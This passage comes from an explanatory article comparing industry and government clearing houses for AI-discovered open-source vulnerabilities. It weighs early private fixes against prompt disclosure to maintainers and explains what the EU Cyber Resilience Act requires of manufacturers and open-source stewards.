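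| | Athena | Lightwell | Akrites | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Chainguard | IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat | Linux Foundation | US Treasury, with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War |
| Participants | More than two dozen organisations at launch, including banks, Cisco and Cloudflare | Eleven named banks and payment companies as partners | About 20 founding members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft | Anyone can report a flaw; the government did not name participating companies at launch |
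| Payment | Chainguard sells the patched packages | Annual subscription | Membership fees and one to ten engineers per member | Existing government resources |
| Maintainers' role | Receive the finished fix through Akrites | Review fixes that Red Hat submits | Review and release fixes, with early involvement where possible | May receive reports through a government-funded coordinator |
| First to get a fix | Members and Chainguard's customers | Subscribers | Not fully specified | Not specified |
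| Status | Running since June; first disclosures to maintainers planned for July | One service on general sale, another only for financial firms | In testing in late August; automated intake planned for September | Running since July |

Lightwell is for companies that can't just install the newest version of a library, perhaps because they have heavily modified an old one or depend on behaviour that has since changed. According to Techzine, a customer reports a flaw confidentially, and IBM and Red Hat test a fix and return a patch suitable for production. They backport the fix to the version the customer already runs and deliver it as a signed package with a software bill of materials (SBOM). *Red Hat's $5 billion answer to Mythos*, in The Stack, notes that Red Hat has always done this kind of work and that customers who pay a premium will decide the priorities.

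Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched on 25 June, is meant to send fixes to the original project "on maintainers' terms". Its shared response team checks findings, prepares patches and handles disclosure. Francis Perron (2026), who directs the team, wrote on the oss-security mailing list that Akrites would by default validate each finding, remove duplicates and have a patch ready before any disclosure. He also promised to try to involve maintainers early in writing the fix. These aims can conflict, since the team can't involve a maintainer without telling her about the flaw. Perron allows for exceptions, which would suit projects like Go, whose maintainers asked Patch the Planet for reports without patches.

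Another subscriber to the list worried that Akrites would duplicate the private list on which distributions prepare updates. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied that distributions use their list only for the last stage, after a project has written its fix. Perron agreed and said Akrites was looking into working with the distributions.

Unlike these broad programmes, OSERA covers only the financial industry. Seven financial institutions and FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for finance, announced in mid-2026 that they intended to form it, according to a newsletter from the foundation.

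The same companies appear in several of these programmes. JPMorganChase is a member of Athena and Akrites and a partner in Lightwell, and Chainguard, IBM and Red Hat all belong to Akrites. Shared members make cooperation easier, but they could also report the same flaw to several programmes. Each clearing house can remove only the duplicates it receives, so if Lightwell and Athena both wrote a fix for the same flaw, the maintainer could receive two patches and have to choose between them.

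### Gold Eagle's first months

President Trump ordered the government to create a clearing house on 2 June 2026, and the White House (2026) announced it as Gold Eagle in July. People report flaws through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs for its coordination centre, CERT/CC. Software there will sort the reports and pass the important ones to CERT/CC's analysts, who may contact the maintainers.

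In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris warned a month after the launch that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. According to Saini, GitHub had a similar problem with its public advisory database. Between March and May, it made more than 6,000 advisory decisions a month and still received more advisories than it could review.

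Critics also objected to the Treasury's leading role. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which helps explain the choice, but researchers and maintainers have worked with CERT/CC and CISA for many years. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the software company Corridor, wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead. Corridor is a founding member of Athena, so he has a stake in whether the government competes with private efforts.

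Companies also had legal reasons for caution. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) noted in late July that the government had not explained how it would keep submitted flaws confidential or decide which to handle first. Cybersecurity Dive reported that participants' protection from lawsuits depended on a law that Congress had extended only until the end of September.

Gold Eagle may be most useful for telling operators of power plants or hospitals which patches are urgent. Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, and several other experts supported this part of the plan because the government knows more than most companies about which systems foreign hackers are targeting. This guidance would speed up the last steps of the update chain, where the hospital in the Log4j example lost most of its time, but it would do little for a maintainer who has not yet written the fix.

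A database of unrepaired flaws is also a valuable target for attackers. Moussouris asked why anyone would attack a thousand projects separately "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The same risk applies to Athena, Lightwell and Akrites, and to the findings that Anthropic has not yet reported.

### What the published volumes count

At Athena's launch, Lorenc reported more than 20,000 findings processed and 2,000 patches across 500 projects, as quoted in Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches across 500 open source projects* (2026). He expected the first coordinated disclosures about a month later. Most or all of the 2,000 patches were therefore still private, so they can't be compared with the 629 that maintainers had released for flaws Anthropic reported.

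Three weeks later, Chainguard had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities. It said 42% were rated high or critical and attackers could reach 86% over a network. It did not say how many were duplicates, how many were false or who assigned the severity ratings. Maintainers often rate flaws much lower than the model that found them did, as Garrity's comparison showed for Claude. The announcement gives two different figures, 7% and 11%, for the share of flaws in packages more than five years old.

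Christopher Robinson, Akrites' chief technology officer, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that Akrites had received thousands of reports by late August, and estimated that 30% were duplicates. If that share holds, removing duplicates would spare maintainers 300 of every 1,000 reports, or 900 hours of work at three hours of triage each. The saving would be smaller if maintainers could have recognised the duplicates quickly, and Akrites' staff have to do some of the work instead.

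The main figures published for Lightwell are the $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers that IBM and Red Hat committed. At the hypothetical $200,000 per engineer per year used earlier, $5 billion would pay 20,000 people for 15 months, so either most of them will work on Lightwell part-time or the commitment is short. The $5 billion is still about 700 times Alpha-Omega's annual budget. The White House gave no volumes for Gold Eagle at its launch, and Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline so that people could later tell whether the programme had helped.

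### OpenUK's criticism and the operators' reasons

Saini objects that companies now repair a public good first for organisations that can pay. A flaw in a free library affects everyone who uses it, but subscribers get the repaired version while other users, and perhaps the maintainer, don't know the flaw exists. Some of the companies involved share this worry. Mehran Farimani, who heads RapidFort, an Akrites member, said the answer was not to "fragment the ecosystem behind proprietary walls".

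Openwall's distribution lists also give some organisations advance notice, but Debian's volunteers get it at the same time as Red Hat. Neither may ship the fix until the embargo ends, and the embargo lasts at most 14 days. Athena, by contrast, is designed to ship patched copies early and lets the submitter set the length of the embargo.

The operators argue that early publication would help attackers most, because they can use AI to turn a public fix into an attack within hours. According to SecurityWeek, the Linux Foundation said it would judge Akrites by "patch deployment, not publication". Large organisations also need time to test an update, and protecting their systems also protects people who are not subscribers, such as a payment network's customers.

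Another argument for subscriptions is that they pay engineers to write fixes and backports that volunteers have no time for. Red Hat promises to submit its Lightwell fixes to the original projects for review, a policy it calls "upstream-always". Chainguard contributes money and engineers to Akrites. If these fixes reach the projects promptly and are well made, subscribers are paying for repairs that everyone eventually gets.

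The argument for secrecy is weaker when attackers can find a flaw without seeing the fix. Corbet raised this objection when the Linux Foundation announced Akrites, writing that flaws discovered by language models "are not secret" and that confidentiality might only delay repairs. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated for the RAND Corporation that about 5.7% of privately held flaws are rediscovered each year. A rate that low would support the operators' case for secrecy. But Torvalds has complained about researchers reporting the same kernel flaws, which suggests that the rate is now much higher, at least for flaws that popular tools can find.

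Private fixes can also leak. Claude Mythos Preview built exploits from Windows patches without the source code, so an attacker who obtained one member's patched build could compare it with the public version to find the flaw. As with the distribution lists, the risk grows with each recipient. If each of 100 recipients had the same hypothetical 1% chance of leaking the fix, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. Selling early access to more customers therefore makes it more likely that attackers will learn of the flaw while people outside the programme still have no fix.

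Saini concedes that the operators' reasoning is "not obviously wrong" and asks for two figures that none of them had published:

- the delay between a member receiving a fixed build and the fix reaching the project's public code
- the share of processed findings for which the project accepts a fix

### A private fix that ships four weeks early

In a hypothetical case, a member submits a flaw in the parsing library on day 0, and the clearing house finishes a fix on day 7. A bank in the programme installs new builds in three days. A small company outside the programme installs public releases in one day, and the hospital from the Log4j example takes 155 days. The maintainer needs a week to review the patch and release a new version.

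The table shows the day each organisation becomes safe, depending on when the clearing house tells the maintainer and whether members get the fix early.

| | Members get the fix on day 7; maintainer told on day 28 | Members get the fix on day 7; maintainer told on day 7 | Maintainer told on day 7; no early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 35 | 14 | 14 |
| Bank | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| Small company | 36 | 15 | 15 |
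| Hospital | 190 | 169 | 169 |
| Saini's delay | 28 days | 7 days | None |

Telling the maintainer on day 7 instead of day 28 protects the small company and the hospital three weeks sooner, and the bank is protected on the same day either way. If an attacker independently found the flaw on day 12, the small company would be exposed for three days instead of 24. Early access alone gives the bank a week's advantage, which is much easier to defend than withholding the flaw from the maintainer.

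The choice is harder if members are slow. Suppose the bank needs 30 days to test the build. It would be safe on day 37, so a public release on day 14 would let attackers study the fix for 23 days while the bank is still vulnerable. The bank would want the clearing house to delay the release, which would make everyone else wait for the fix. Akrites could face the same pressure. It has promised to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can target them, but it didn't explain in its launch announcement whether those operators will get fixes before the public or how long a release could wait for them.

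A maximum delay, such as Openwall's 14 days, would limit this problem. It would allow the first week of early access in the example but stop a slow member from holding up everyone else for a month.

### How many fixes could reach upstream

Chainguard writes that only about 6% of one major programme's findings get upstream. It doesn't name the programme, but the figure matches Anthropic's dashboard in May, which showed that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws. Chainguard estimates that even well-run disclosure might reach at most half of the projects, because many maintainers are overworked, impossible to contact or no longer involved.

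Saini's second measure needs a careful definition because not every finding calls for an upstream fix. Suppose a clearing house processes 1,000 findings, of which 300 are duplicates and 400 concern flaws already fixed in the latest version. If maintainers accept 90 fixes for the remaining 300, that is 9% of all findings but 30% of those that needed an upstream fix. An operator should publish both percentages, along with the number of private fixes it has shipped. Otherwise a clearing house could improve its score by accepting fewer findings about old versions, even though the people running those versions need help too.

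Akrites promises to serve as "maintainer of last resort" for important packages with no active maintainer, releasing a fix for the latest version. Eli Schwartz, a Gentoo developer, had heard that it would also step in when a project was too slow. Wheeler, who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that it would do so only when nobody is maintaining the package.

The launch announcement does not define an active maintainer. Curl's maintainers refused vulnerability reports for a month but had not abandoned the project. Libxml2's volunteers are also active, though they don't promise to fix flaws on anyone's schedule. Akrites would take a decision away from the people who own the project if it treated a refusal as absence. But if it steps in only after maintainers have left, users of a slow but active project could stay exposed for a long time. In that case, Akrites could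 still publish a separate patched version, as the licence allows, without claiming to be the maintainer.

Akrites also needs a way to deliver its fixed version of a library. Programs fetch libraries from a registry by name, so a fixed copy under a new name would reach only the developers who switched to it. Taking over the old name requires the registry's consent. Two of Akrites' founding members could help, since Sonatype runs Maven Central and GitHub owns npm. The registries would have to be careful, because an attacker like Jia Tan could also claim to be rescuing an abandoned package.

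### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Lightwell's and Athena's commitments to maintainers are voluntary. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation that entered into force in December 2024, will make some sharing compulsory. It covers manufacturers, meaning companies that supply software or connected devices commercially in the EU under their own name. Under Article 13, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product, including an open-source one, must do three things:

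1. It must report the flaw to whoever makes or maintains the component.
2. It must repair the flaw in its own product without delay.
3. If it has written a fix for the component, it must share the code or documentation with the maintainer.

These duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the EU market by then are exempt from them unless the manufacturer substantially modifies the product later. A breach can cost up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

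The Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, and they cover older products too. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must warn a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, within 24 hours and send them a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The duty does not cover flaws that a company has found with AI but that nobody is known to have exploited, so most of Athena's 40,000 findings would probably be exempt.

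Foundations have lighter duties. The Act calls an organisation an open-source steward if it gives sustained support to particular open-source projects intended for commercial use, and Apache is a likely example. From December 2027 stewards must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities. They must also report exploited flaws, to the extent that they take part in development, and serious incidents affecting the systems they provide for development. They can't be fined under the Act. A volunteer who publishes a library non-commercially is neither a manufacturer nor a steward, and has no duty to repair anything.

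### Whether the Act would return fixes to maintainers

Some companies keep their fixes in private copies of open-source code, as Apple appeared to do with libxml2. The Act should get more of these fixes to maintainers. For products it covers, a manufacturer that repairs a flaw in such a copy will have to offer the fix to the maintainer.

It should also shorten the delay that Saini wants to measure. The duty to report begins when the manufacturer identifies the flaw. In the worked example, a router maker that submitted the flaw on day 0 could not safely rely on a clearing house that waits until day 28 to tell the maintainer. The router maker would have to write to her itself or choose a clearing house that contacts her early. But Article 13 sets no fixed deadline for sharing the fix, so a manufacturer could report a flaw at once and send the patch much later. The Act also lets manufacturers,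 in justified cases, delay publishing details of a repaired flaw until users have had a chance to install the update.

Many of the organisations that pay for early fixes are not legally manufacturers. A bank that repairs a library on its internal servers supplies no product, so it owes the maintainer nothing under Article 13. It might have a duty if the same library were in the app it gives to customers. Chainguard and Red Hat sell patched packages, so they would probably count as manufacturers of those packages in the EU and would then have to share their fixes with maintainers. The duty to provide free security updates covers users of their own products, so it would not require them to give everyone else the fixes at the same time.

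A fix that reaches a maintainer may also be unusable. A manufacturer can satisfy the rule with a patch for the three-year-old version in its product, which the maintainer then has to adapt to the current code. She can reject the patch or leave it unread. Once the manufacturer has sent it, the Act doesn't require the manufacturer to do anything more, such as pay for her review or help with the release.

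It could even add to her workload. If 50 manufacturers use the same library and the same AI scanner, each may have to report the same flaw. If she took 15 minutes to read each report and recognise the duplicate, she would lose more than 12 hours, about what a volunteer with three hours a week has in a month. A clearing house could save her most of that time by sending one report and one tested patch on behalf of all 50, provided the authorities accept a joint report as meeting each company's duty.
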